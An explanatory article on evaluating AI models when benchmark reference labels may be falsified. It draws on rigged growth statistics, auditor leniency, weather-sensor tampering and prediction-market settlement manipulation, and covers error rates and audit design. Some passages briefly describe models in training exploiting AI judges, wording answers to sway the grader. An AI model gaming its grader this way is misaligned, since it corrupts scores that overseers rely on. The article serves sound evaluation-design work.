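# Evaluating AI systems when the reference labels may be falsified

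## Labels, reality and the ways they come apart

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, a recorded answer for each, and a rule for comparing a model's output with that answer. The recorded answer is the *reference label*, also called the "ground truth", "gold label" or "answer key". The *source* is whoever or whatever produces the label, such as an exam board, a paid annotator, a statistical office, an auditor, a thermometer or another AI model. Researchers and buyers use benchmark scores to choose between models, and developers use much the same comparison to train models.

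Both uses assume the label is correct. Labels are often wrong by accident, and the field has a fair amount of experience with such errors. But some sources benefit from a particular answer, such as a government that promised growth, a company under audit, or a bettor with money on tomorrow's temperature. If they control the labels, they can falsify them, and a model can then score well by reproducing the falsehood.

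### From label to score, and from label to reward

The usual score is accuracy, which NIST's *New Report*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. "Correct" here means only that the output agrees with the reference label. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where a program gives the point only if the output and the label are the same. GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, is scored this way. If its key had 42 for a problem whose answer is 48, a model would lose the point for answering 48 and gain it for answering 42.

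Critics of benchmarks mostly worry about the conclusions people draw from scores. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the leap from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to a claim about reasoning ability, and points out that adding more questions does nothing to justify it. Bad labels cause an earlier problem, because they make the count of 430 itself wrong. Adding more questions doesn't fix that either if their labels come from the same source.

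Training turns the comparison into a reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the steps for a common form of reinforcement learning. The model under training (the *policy*) answers the same question several times. A *verifier*, meaning the program, test suite or model that decides whether an answer earns reward, gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then compares each attempt with its group:

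advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the true answer to a yes/no question is no, and the policy answers no in six attempts out of eight. With a correct label, each no has an advantage of about +0.58 and each yes about −1.73. With a false label the signs flip, so the two wrong answers have the largest positive advantage in the group. A false label in training therefore makes the model more likely to answer wrongly, whereas in a benchmark it only lowers a good model's score by one point.

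### The label as a report

JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the international vocabulary of measurement science, has separate entries for "true quantity value" and "measured quantity value". Machine learning is less strict about this distinction. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) identifies a usage in which "ground truth" means whatever the labellers label, with no claim about anything beyond it.

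*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark for contract review. Human reviewers labeled 15 of its 54 directories by deciding whether contract clauses broke the rules. The researchers then tuned a strong model until it came within 0.3 of the human scores on average, and used it to label the other 39. They concede that a score on those 39 directories measures agreement with that model.

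Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that people and technologies construct every ground truth through choices that often go unreported. That seems right about the choices, since somebody decides what to count, whom to ask and when to stop asking. But some labels are still better than others, because a statistical office that has defined growth can still publish a number it did not get by applying that definition.

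### Honest error and falsification

An *honest error* is a wrong label that nobody gains from. Random honest errors, such as misclicks, are fairly benign. If a share *e* of yes/no labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy *a* will score *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* on average. With one label in ten flipped, a 90% model scores 82% and an 80% model scores 74%, so the gap narrows but the better model still scores higher.

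Test sets commonly have a few per cent of their labels wrong. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about the running time and memory use of programs, cites an estimate from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, with 6% wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection for image recognition. The 2021 paper also compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correction. Removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking of the top five models. But on only the images whose labels could be corrected, the models ranked very differently under the original and corrected labels, possibly because some had learned the same mistakes from their training data.

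That can happen when honest errors are systematic. For example, annotators who cannot tell two breeds of dog apart may always write down the more common one. The way a benchmark's makers choose questions can also concentrate errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard and found that keeping the images that models fail also keeps the images with bad labels. This happens because a model is marked wrong when it correctly identifies a mislabelled image. A human annotator judged 41% of the labels in a sample to be wrong, although nobody had cheated.

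A *falsified* label is a wrong label that exists because someone gains from it. Falsified labels are wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out as the number of labels grows. For example, a government that wants to appear to have met its target will record misses as hits, but has no reason to record hits as misses. A second source under the same pressure will make errors in the same direction, so agreement between the two will look like confirmation even when both are wrong.

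Errors are also concentrated where falsification brings the largest gain. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, compared reported growth with target growth for Chinese local governments. Prefectures met or narrowly beat their targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them, and for provinces the ratio was about four. There is no obvious reason why honest measurement would produce a jump exactly at the target. An average error rate can therefore mislead an evaluator. A statistical office could be right in 97% of cases but wrong in most of the close ones, where people need a label to settle the question.

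Falsifiers can also adapt to audits, whereas an annotator's accidental errors don't shift to other parts of the dataset when spot checks are announced. A falsifier who knows which items the auditors will examine can leave those alone and alter others. If the auditors look for a cluster of figures just above the target, the office can report half a point more. An error rate from last year's audit may therefore describe only how the source behaved under that audit.

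Honest systematic error and falsification are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition, because datasets don't record motive. A grader paid per answer saves time by skimming long ones, and the resulting errors lean towards whichever verdict is quickest to give. An evaluator can rarely prove intent, but can usually work out who gains from which label and use that to decide which labels to check.

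### Four routes to a bad label

Interference can enter at different points between the world and the label:

- Someone alters the record: an office measures growth of 4.8% and publishes 5.1%.
- Someone tampers with the instrument: French police are investigating whether this happened to a temperature sensor at a Paris airport after a spike paid off for a bettor, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).
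- Someone briefly moves the quantity itself: a region that is short of its target borrows money and builds roads before the year ends.
- The model under evaluation influences the measurement: it words an answer to win over the AI judge that grades it.

An altered record disagrees with the worksheets behind it, but a tampered instrument puts the same false reading in both, so the evidence has to come from another source. In the airport case, for example, no other weather station nearby recorded the spike.

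Manipulation is harder to detect when it changes the quantity itself, because accurate measurements will confirm the reported figure. In *Taming Cycles*, Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found that Chinese regions short of their growth targets raised infrastructure investment, land sales and local government debt to close the gap. Over 2011–2019, overly optimistic targets added debt worth 14.0% of GDP. Growth figures also tracked corporate revenue, household demand and productivity less closely. For such a region, the label "yes, growth beat its target" could be true and still mislead anyone who took it as a sign of economic health. The finding also makes the jump that Lyu and colleagues measured harder to interpret, because officials can produce such a jump either by falsifying the figures or by spending enough to make them true.

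A model can influence the judge that labels its answers even when no human is dishonest. Rad and colleagues note that AI judges can be exploited, and training encourages models to exploit them because it makes any behavior that earns reward more frequent. This distorts comparisons between models in a different way from altered data. An altered growth figure is the same for every model tested, but a model that is good at swaying the judge is graded more generously than its rivals.

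Two adages from the 1970s describe pressures that can separate labels from reality. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 article on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald T. Campbell set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it monitors. Campbell's law is explicitly about corruption, whereas Goodhart's can operate while every published figure is accurate, as with the borrowed roads.

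AI benchmarks have long had high stakes. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, and how results on ImageNet ended it in 2012.

### Error rates, J and the audit sample

Two error rates help measure how far to trust a label or a verifier. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers marked as right, and the *false negative rate* is the share of right answers marked as wrong. If a test suite passes 20 of 100 faulty programs and fails 10 of 100 correct ones, its false positive rate is 20% and its false negative rate is 10%.

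In 1950, W. J. Youden proposed combining the two error rates into a single number for rating diagnostic tests. *Youden's index*, or J, is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, so the test suite has a J of 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker with a J of 0 is uninformative because it passes wrong answers as often as right ones, and one with a negative J is misleading because it passes wrong answers more often.

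A single J for a whole benchmark can hide falsification. A checker might be perfect on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the other 10%, where somebody gains from false labels. If the share of right answers is the same in both groups, J is 0.8 overall, which looks healthy, but −1 on the falsified questions.

Computing any of these rates requires knowing which answers are right. Comparing several graders is not enough, because, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out, disagreement among evaluators cannot show which verdict is correct. The researchers therefore had people label the same episodes without seeing any automated verdict. Even then, two annotators using the same policy document found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an AI agent had complied with it. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark on whether claims in peer reviews hold up, similarly checks its automated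 labels against 300 hand-labelled items, 37.5% of the total.

An *audit sample* is a random subset of items whose true answers someone establishes independently, at higher cost. Because the selection is random, the sample's error rate can be used to estimate the rate in the whole set, and a falsifier can't predict which items will be checked. Auditors who check only suspicious items may well find more errors, but they learn little about the rest. Independence matters just as much, because someone who rereads an altered ledger will get the same false answer.

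### The growth-target example

In a hypothetical benchmark, each of 1,000 yes/no questions asks whether growth in a particular region and year beat its official target. The true answer is yes for 400 and no for 600. The labels come from a statistical office that reports every true yes correctly but half of the true noes as yes.

| Truth | Reported as yes | Reported as no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
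| Growth beat the target | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Growth did not beat the target | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

30% of the labels are false, and all of the false ones are yeses, so a "no" is always true but a "yes" is false about 43% of the time (300 out of 700). A random audit of 100 questions would turn up about 30 false labels. The example is simplified in that it doesn't specify which misses the office relabels as "yes". A real office would presumably start with the narrow ones.

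We give the test to two models. The *reality-matching model* gives the true answer 90% of the time, regardless of what the office reported, perhaps because it learned to rely on electricity use and freight traffic. The *label-matching model* gives the office's answer 90% of the time, regardless of what happened to the economy, perhaps because it learned from years of official announcements. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each model's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions.

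Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models on the 700 questions with honest labels. On the 300 with falsified labels, the reality-matching model answers no 270 times, so it is 90% accurate about what is true, while the label-matching model answers yes 270 times, so it is 90% accurate about the labels. A bond trader who needs to guess tomorrow's announcement would reasonably want the label-matching model, but a lender deciding whether the region can repay a loan needs the reality-matching one. The benchmark ranks the label-matching model first because it scores answers against the office's labels.

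## Choosing sources that are hard to falsify

In the growth-target example, the evaluator takes every label from an office that answers to the government whose target is at stake. A different source or a differently worded question might have avoided the false labels. Choosing either is probably less work than finding and correcting false labels afterwards.

### Judging a source before using it

Five questions cover most of what an evaluator needs to know:

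1. Who gains from a false label, and in which direction? Officials, companies and annotators are the obvious candidates, but so are bettors and bondholders who have never heard of the benchmark.
2. Who could produce one? This means everyone who handles the figure between the event and its publication. For a thermometer, it includes anyone who can walk up to it.
3. Who could notice? The most useful checks come from people who have their own data and don't depend on the source for a job or a licence.
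4. What would it cost the falsifier? Count the effort of producing the false label as well as the punishment if it comes to light.
5. Does the source revise its figures later, and does it keep the old ones available?

Roughly, falsifying a label pays when

(1 − p) × G > C + p × L

where G is the gain, C is the cost of producing the false label, p is the chance that someone exposes it in time to cancel the gain, and L is the penalty that follows exposure. Suppose a false growth figure is worth 100 to a governor, costs 5 to produce and carries a penalty of 50. Falsifying then pays on average as long as p is below about 63%. If the governor had to alter three sets of records at a cost of 5 each, the threshold would only fall to about 57%.

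An evaluator will rarely have good numbers for any of these and can do little about G or L, but can affect C and p by choosing a different source. In the governor's case, picking regions where outsiders can check the figures would help more than picking ones with more paperwork.

Revisions can change a label without any dishonesty. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of job growth in May from 144,000 to 19,000. This changed the answer to "Did the US add at least 100,000 jobs in May 2025?" from yes to no. An evaluator therefore has to record which version of a figure each label comes from. A history of revisions that embarrassed the government is also modest evidence that a statistical office is free to correct itself. But an office under pressure could publish a flattering first estimate and correct it months later, when fewer people are looking.

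### State statistics

The same BLS report lowered its estimates of job growth for May and June by 258,000 in total. Later that day President Donald Trump fired the head of the bureau, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged that the numbers were rigged. He offered no evidence, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, estimated how much the dismissal raised economic uncertainty. They used an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy. It rose about 50%, from 251 in the week before the dismissal to 378 in the week that began that day. But the job revisions came out that morning, and a Federal Reserve governor, Adriana Kugler, announced her resignation that afternoon. The researchers first subtracted the rise that a revision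 of that size would normally bring, based on job reports since 1985. They then used news searches to estimate how much of the rest was due to the dismissal. Comparing articles about McEntarfer with articles about Kugler gave a rise of 33%. Counting only the share of "uncertainty" articles that also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau gave 9%, their preferred estimate.

From this they derived a loss of roughly $20 billion in output, and a benefit from public trust of about $25 for every $1 of the bureau's budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it depends heavily on newspaper coverage, since a widely reported dismissal will raise an index of newspaper articles. One of the four, Erica Groshen, ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017. The study estimates the cost of losing trust and doesn't examine whether the job figures were accurate.

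The best evidence for the accuracy of the bureau's figures is that it kept publishing bad news. Mutikani notes that it reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026. On 7 August 2026, it published the largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal, a few hours before the Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does have problems with data quality, but they don't come from falsification. Short of money, it reduced the sample behind its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Because of a 43-day government shutdown, it has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. A benchmark that relied on those series now has noisier or missing labels.

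The Department of Commerce has gone further and changed its rules. It oversees the Census Bureau, the national weather and ocean agency, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. Its January 2025 policy included a commitment that findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The department replaced that policy on 19 August 2026. In *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) counted ten mentions of "inappropriate influence" and four of "political interference" in the old policy, and none of either in the new one.

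The new order, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), still prohibits fabrication and falsification and requires agencies to correct any information that contains them. It defines falsification to include leaving out data or results so that the research record is inaccurate. Wolfers reads the new rules as allowing officials to suppress findings. That seems right for a finished report that officials never release, but less clearly right for a table with inconvenient rows left out.

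The order also affects who could notice falsification. An official designated by the Commerce Secretary decides whether an allegation deserves an investigation. If an agency has no procedure of its own, that official also picks the five employees who investigate. Allegations against staff who work directly under the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary go to the department's inspector general instead.

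Some protection remains outside the Commerce order. NPR describes a separate federal rule, based on a 2018 law, that requires statistical agencies to produce data free from undue influence. The order also doesn't apply to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, because it belongs to the Department of Labor.

An evaluator should judge each series separately, because the same agency can issue both a regular survey with published methods and a one-off report. Three weeks after the change, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn’t* that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the figures published so far were fake. He made one exception, for a Census Bureau report issued the day before the new order. The report claimed that 24,000 noncitizens had voted in the 2020 election, but it named no authors and described no methods. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, told NPR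 that the bureau's career experts had no part in the report.

Weaker safeguards make future falsification more likely, but they don't prove that anyone has falsified anything. An evaluator who dropped every Commerce figure in August 2026 would have thrown away labels that were, as far as anyone could tell, still good. Private companies that supplied substitutes would have interests of their own. It makes more sense to save a copy of each release on the day it appears, note when the rules changed, and find a second source for the figures the government cares about most. "No evidence of falsification" also means more when outsiders can check a figure. Many can compare the official job numbers with private payroll data, but nobody is in a position to find evidence of falsification in a figure that only the government collects.

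Governments can also distort a benchmark by withholding figures. Wolfers gives the example of Venezuela, which stopped publishing inflation figures as its economic crisis deepened. Suppose the office in the growth-target example withheld 300 of its 600 misses instead of reporting them as hits. The evaluator would be left with 700 questions, all with true labels, but the share of yes answers would rise from 40% to 57%, and so would the accuracy of a model that always answered yes. Evaluators should therefore record how many questions they had to drop and why.

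### Audited reports

An outside auditor usually examines and signs company accounts and environmental reports, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports problems, such as false figures, may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, so lenient auditors will tend to win business even without bribes.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the existing one. Under the new system:

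- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who came by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the existing system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit, much as the growth figures of Chinese prefectures bunch just above their targets. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when the true share was 59%. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. The plants under the new system also reduced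 their pollution.

The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A flat fee alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because auditors who earn the same whatever they report have no reason to climb the chimney and take a measurement.

An AI developer creates the same conflict of interest when it selects and pays the company that grades its models. A benchmark's organiser could copy the Gujarat design by assigning graders at random, paying them from a common fund and regrading a sample of their work to check it. The regrading would add expense, and the organiser would have to persuade somebody to pay into the fund.

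### Forecasting questions

Questions about the future are useful for testing AI models because no model can have seen the answers in training. Prediction markets are a convenient source of them. Their users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) tested betting strategies on thousands of forecasts by AI models. As they point out, nobody can observe an event's true probability, so in practice researchers score forecasts against the outcome. The reference label is then whatever outcome the market settles on, and every trader stands to gain or lose money on it. Sometimes the forecaster also has money at stake, as when Gu and colleagues ran an AI agent with real money for a month on Kalshi, a US exchange.

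The suspected tampering at a Paris airport shows how little money it might take to falsify a label. On 15 April 2026 a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded an unusual jump in temperature. NPR reports that a trader on Polymarket, another prediction market, had bet $119 that the day's high would pass the equivalent of 64°F and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was about 20 times the trader's usual stake. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, the trader deleted the account, and the French weather service said someone had filed a complaint with the airport police.

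Weather watchers and traders on internet forums suggested that somebody warmed the sensor with a hair dryer or a lighter, but this has not been established. No published evidence places the trader, or anyone working with the trader, at the sensor.

The size of the payout implies that the contracts cost about half a cent each, so traders put the chance of such a warm day at around 0.5%. Long shots like this are the most tempting outcomes to fake, because a small stake wins a large sum. Faking them also does the most damage to a benchmark, because the false label heavily penalizes a model that sensibly gave the event a 1% chance. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but that doesn't help much, because anyone who could reach that one sensor could do the same there.

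### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

The market for short bets on Bitcoin provides thousands of settlements to compare, whereas the Paris case has only one suspicious reading. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026 Polymarket settled each contract with a single reading from an automatic feed that combines prices from many exchanges.

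A trader who holds "up" contracts can wait until the last few seconds and, if the price of Bitcoin is close to its starting level, buy enough Bitcoin to push the price above that level. The trader may lose a little on the Bitcoin but collects on the contracts. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 16,000 contracts from the first two months.

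They found that after the launch, net order flow (purchases minus sales) in the final ten seconds was about 50% larger on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of contracts that were still close to even just before the end, where a push to the price could decide the outcome. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the close contracts and a tenth in the others. If traders had been reacting to real news, the price should have stayed where it was.

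Dai and colleagues doubt the innocent explanation that these orders come from dealers who have sold many "up" contracts and are buying Bitcoin as insurance against having to pay out. They argue that a dealer would build up such a position gradually, whereas these orders arrive in one burst. Large late orders also appear in contracts that are almost decided, when a dealer has hardly any risk left to insure.

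To estimate the effect on outcomes, the researchers classed the 10% of contracts with the most unusual order flow at the end, about 1,600, as manipulated. They then looked at contracts in which one side had a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close. The favourite lost 1% of the time in normal contracts, but 34% of the time in manipulated ones where the late orders went against it. Part of that difference comes from the method, because selecting contracts with heavy late trading also selects ones whose price moved late for reasons other than manipulation.

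The estimates of who gained need similar care. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of roughly 243,000, that together made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and broke even on the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the manipulated contracts. But the researchers selected the 821 accounts by profit, and among 243,000 accounts some will have profited by luck.

The most convincing evidence came after Polymarket changed the settlement rule. On 7 August 2026 it began to use an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price itself. The late burst of orders largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won. The researchers applied their method to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million on manipulated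 contracts. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Some of the earlier profits may have been luck, which could explain part of the fall but not the change in order flow. Publicity may also have reduced the manipulation, since Bloomberg had reported the study's first version in July.

The problem had been largely absent from fifteen-minute contracts even under the old rule. Order flow rose by only about 7% at the end of these contracts, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. Dai and colleagues argue that over fifteen minutes ordinary trading usually moves the price well away from its starting level, so a late push is less likely to decide the outcome.

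A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If Bitcoin's price follows a random walk, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so a fifteen-minute contract would end very close to its starting level about 58% as often as a five-minute one (1 ÷ √3). That reduction is too small to account for a drop from 50% to 7%. Perhaps the remaining chances to push the price were too rare to be worth the trouble, or the traders who do this only became active once the five-minute contract existed.

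Every record here is accurate, as were those of the regions that borrowed to meet their growth targets. The label "up" is true of the price at one instant, but it is a poor guide to where Bitcoin was heading, which a forecasting benchmark is presumably meant to test.

### When people vote on the answer

Polymarket uses a system called UMA for questions that need judgement and can't be settled by a sensor or a price feed. A participant proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If it is challenged, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those with more tokens at stake have more votes.

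Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among about 140,000 on Polymarket up to late October 2025. These were only 0.4% of events, but they involved almost a billion dollars of trading. The paper warns that a small group could sway a vote if it holds many of the tokens or if few others take part. A voter may also have bet on the answer and so stand to gain from the result.

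The best-known dispute concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Trading on the question exceeded $200 million. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit and others didn't. The token holders decided on "no". Traders who lost money complained that a few large holders had controlled the vote, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied. The question never defined a suit, so falsification would be hard to prove even if it had happened. Vague wording makes labels easier to falsify, because a voter with money at stake can give a respectable reason for either answer.

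Language models are a possible replacement for the voters, because they hold no tokens. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputes that had ended in a final decision, and told them to search only for information available before that decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official outcome in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, reached 71.43%.

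These are rates of agreement with the vote, so DeepSeek's 27 disagreements may be the model's mistakes, the voters' mistakes or a mixture. If most of the disputes ended in "no", a model that always answered "no" would also score well. Current models are considerably stronger than these, but a higher rate of agreement would leave the same doubts. To resolve them, someone with no money at stake would have to establish the right answers for an audit sample of disputes.

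The researchers also tested whether models could predict from a question's wording whether it would be disputed. The best of four models was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So question writers can't rely on a model to catch badly defined terms.

### Rules for writing questions, and what they cost

An evaluator who writes new questions, rather than inheriting them, has more control over the sources. The most general protection is to require several independent ones. If each of three sources has a 10% chance of giving a false answer, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If one ministry controls all three, the figure stays at 10%. For a question about the temperature in Paris, the label could be the median of the day's highs at three stations, so that heating one sensor could not raise the label above the higher of the other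 two readings. Requiring several sources takes extra work and leaves fewer usable questions, because many events have only one good source. The question also needs a rule, written in advance, for what happens when the sources disagree. Satellite images of night-time lights can provide a check on reported economic growth, though a much rougher one than a second thermometer provides on temperature.

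Longer measurement windows make a price or a sensor more expensive to manipulate, as the Bitcoin contracts show. Averaging over the last minute has almost no downside for an evaluator, but lengthening the horizon from five minutes to fifteen leaves a third as many questions per day, and each takes longer to resolve. Averages also hide brief events, so they work better for determining whether a month was unusually warm than whether a river overflowed. They don't help against an office that can rewrite the whole series.

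Every question should name the data release that will settle it. "Did the economy grow by more than 5%?" leaves room for argument about the agency, the measure and the date. A better version specifies the agency's first estimate of annual real GDP growth, the table it appears in, and a deadline after which the evaluator will drop the question if there is no figure. First estimates come sooner but include errors that the agency later corrects, while final ones may take years. Naming a sensor or publication lets a falsifier know exactly what to interfere with, so this rule works best when the evaluator also uses several sources.

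A dispute period gives outsiders time to object before a label becomes final. In the Paris case, a few days would have been enough for someone to compare the airport's reading with those of other stations. The evaluator has to accept slower results and appoint someone to hear objections. Requiring a deposit from challengers discourages frivolous objections, but it may also deter people who have good evidence and little money. Whoever rules on objections should publish reasons and have no bet on the outcome or stake in any model's score, which rules out a vote among people who may have placed bets.

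Finally, an evaluator can exclude questions that a bettor could influence. This is the safest rule where it applies, but it removes a lot of useful material, including most questions about a single instrument, a single person's clothing or a price at a particular second. The remaining questions are mostly about large, slow events such as national elections, and a model that does well on those may not do well on more local questions. Evaluators can also easily misjudge what a bettor can influence. In a typical five-minute window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Despite this difference in size, a trader can change the outcome of a bet when Bitcoin is near the price that decides it, by moving the price slightly for a few seconds.

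## Detecting falsified official statistics and company accounts

Statistical offices and companies are often the only source of the figures a benchmark needs. An evaluator can still test those figures against each other or against an outside measurement that the source can't alter.

For economic growth, the best-known outside measurement is the light that satellites record at night, which is much harder for a government to fake than a growth figure. US Air Force weather satellites have collected it since the 1970s. Scientists remove moonlit nights, cloud, forest fires and the northern lights, average the rest over a year, and give each patch of roughly one square kilometre a brightness from 0 to 63. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, appear to have been the first to measure growth in real income this way. They found that 10% more light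 goes with about 3% more GDP (an elasticity of 0.3).

### Do autocracies exaggerate growth?

Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the lights to compare reported growth in autocracies and democracies. The final version, published in 2022, covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In simplified form, it fits this equation to every country and year:

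ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(lights) + country term + year term

GDP is the reported figure. Autocracy is the country's score on an index of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation. The logarithms turn the slopes into elasticities. The country term controls for permanent differences between countries, such as whether they light their motorways, and the year term controls for anything that affects all countries at once, such as a new satellite. That leaves the link between changes in light and changes in reported GDP.

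In the freest countries the slope of that link is *a*, and each point towards autocracy adds *c*. If all governments reported growth equally honestly, and light tracked their economies in the same way, *c* would be about zero. Martinez estimated it at 0.022. Across Freedom House's seven-point scale, that adds about 0.13 to the slope, which is large compared with a typical elasticity of 0.3. An automated rerun of the analysis, posted as *Martinez (2022)*, got 0.0216, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the interpretation.

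Converted into growth rates, the result means that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35% on average. If a certain increase in light goes with 2% growth in a democracy, an autocracy with the same increase will typically report 2.7%. Dividing a particular country's reported growth by 1.35 won't reliably give its true growth, because the overstatement varies between countries. Taken literally, the estimate would also mean that an autocracy whose economy shrank by 2% reports a fall of 2.7%, but a government falsifying its figures would not want to exaggerate a fall.

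The slope matters because autocracies may extend electricity at a different rate from democracies with the same income, which could make their reported growth exceed what their lights suggest even if every figure were honest. Magee and Doces had found such a gap in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (2015). Martinez allows for this explanation in *b* and bases the accusation of falsification on *c*.

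The best evidence that *c* reflects falsification is that the excess growth appears in public investment and government consumption, for which nobody else keeps records. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that autocracies don't inflate the parts of GDP that outsiders can check, such as international trade. An early 2018 draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) also found no excess in private consumption, which household surveys can check.

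The timing of the excess also suggests falsification. In the draft, the excess was larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that were initially eligible for World Bank grants and cheap loans, it appeared only after their incomes had passed the cutoff. Before then, a government that reported higher income could have lost its aid. A rival explanation would have to account for all of these patterns, and it is hard to see why a quirk in the satellite data would produce no excess in exports, or would depend on an aid threshold.

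The size of the overstatement is less certain. The 2018 draft, with 179 countries and data up to 2008, put it at 15% to 30% for the most autocratic regimes. In the official data, only five of the twenty fastest-growing economies from 1992 to 2013 were democracies, but ten were after Martinez's correction. *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development* (Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck, 2024) found that using the corrected figures multiplies the estimated effect of economic freedom on income levels by 1.1 to 1.62. A benchmark on which policies make countries rich would have the same bias if its reference answers relied on the official figures.

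### When light is a poor guide to growth

Outside measurements can disagree with official figures even when nobody has falsified them. Henderson and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund study of Jamaica in the 1990s, which used electricity consumption to check reported growth of 0.3% a year. The study concluded that the official figure was 2.7 percentage points too low because it missed growth in informal businesses.

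One objection to Martinez's estimate is that the sensors saturate. Once a city centre reaches the maximum reading of 63, further growth there raises GDP but not the recorded light, which looks just like exaggerated GDP figures. Only about 0.1% of patches are at the maximum, but they are mostly in rich, dense areas and so produce far more than 0.1% of output. The 2018 draft allowed for saturation and for changes of satellite, and the result held.

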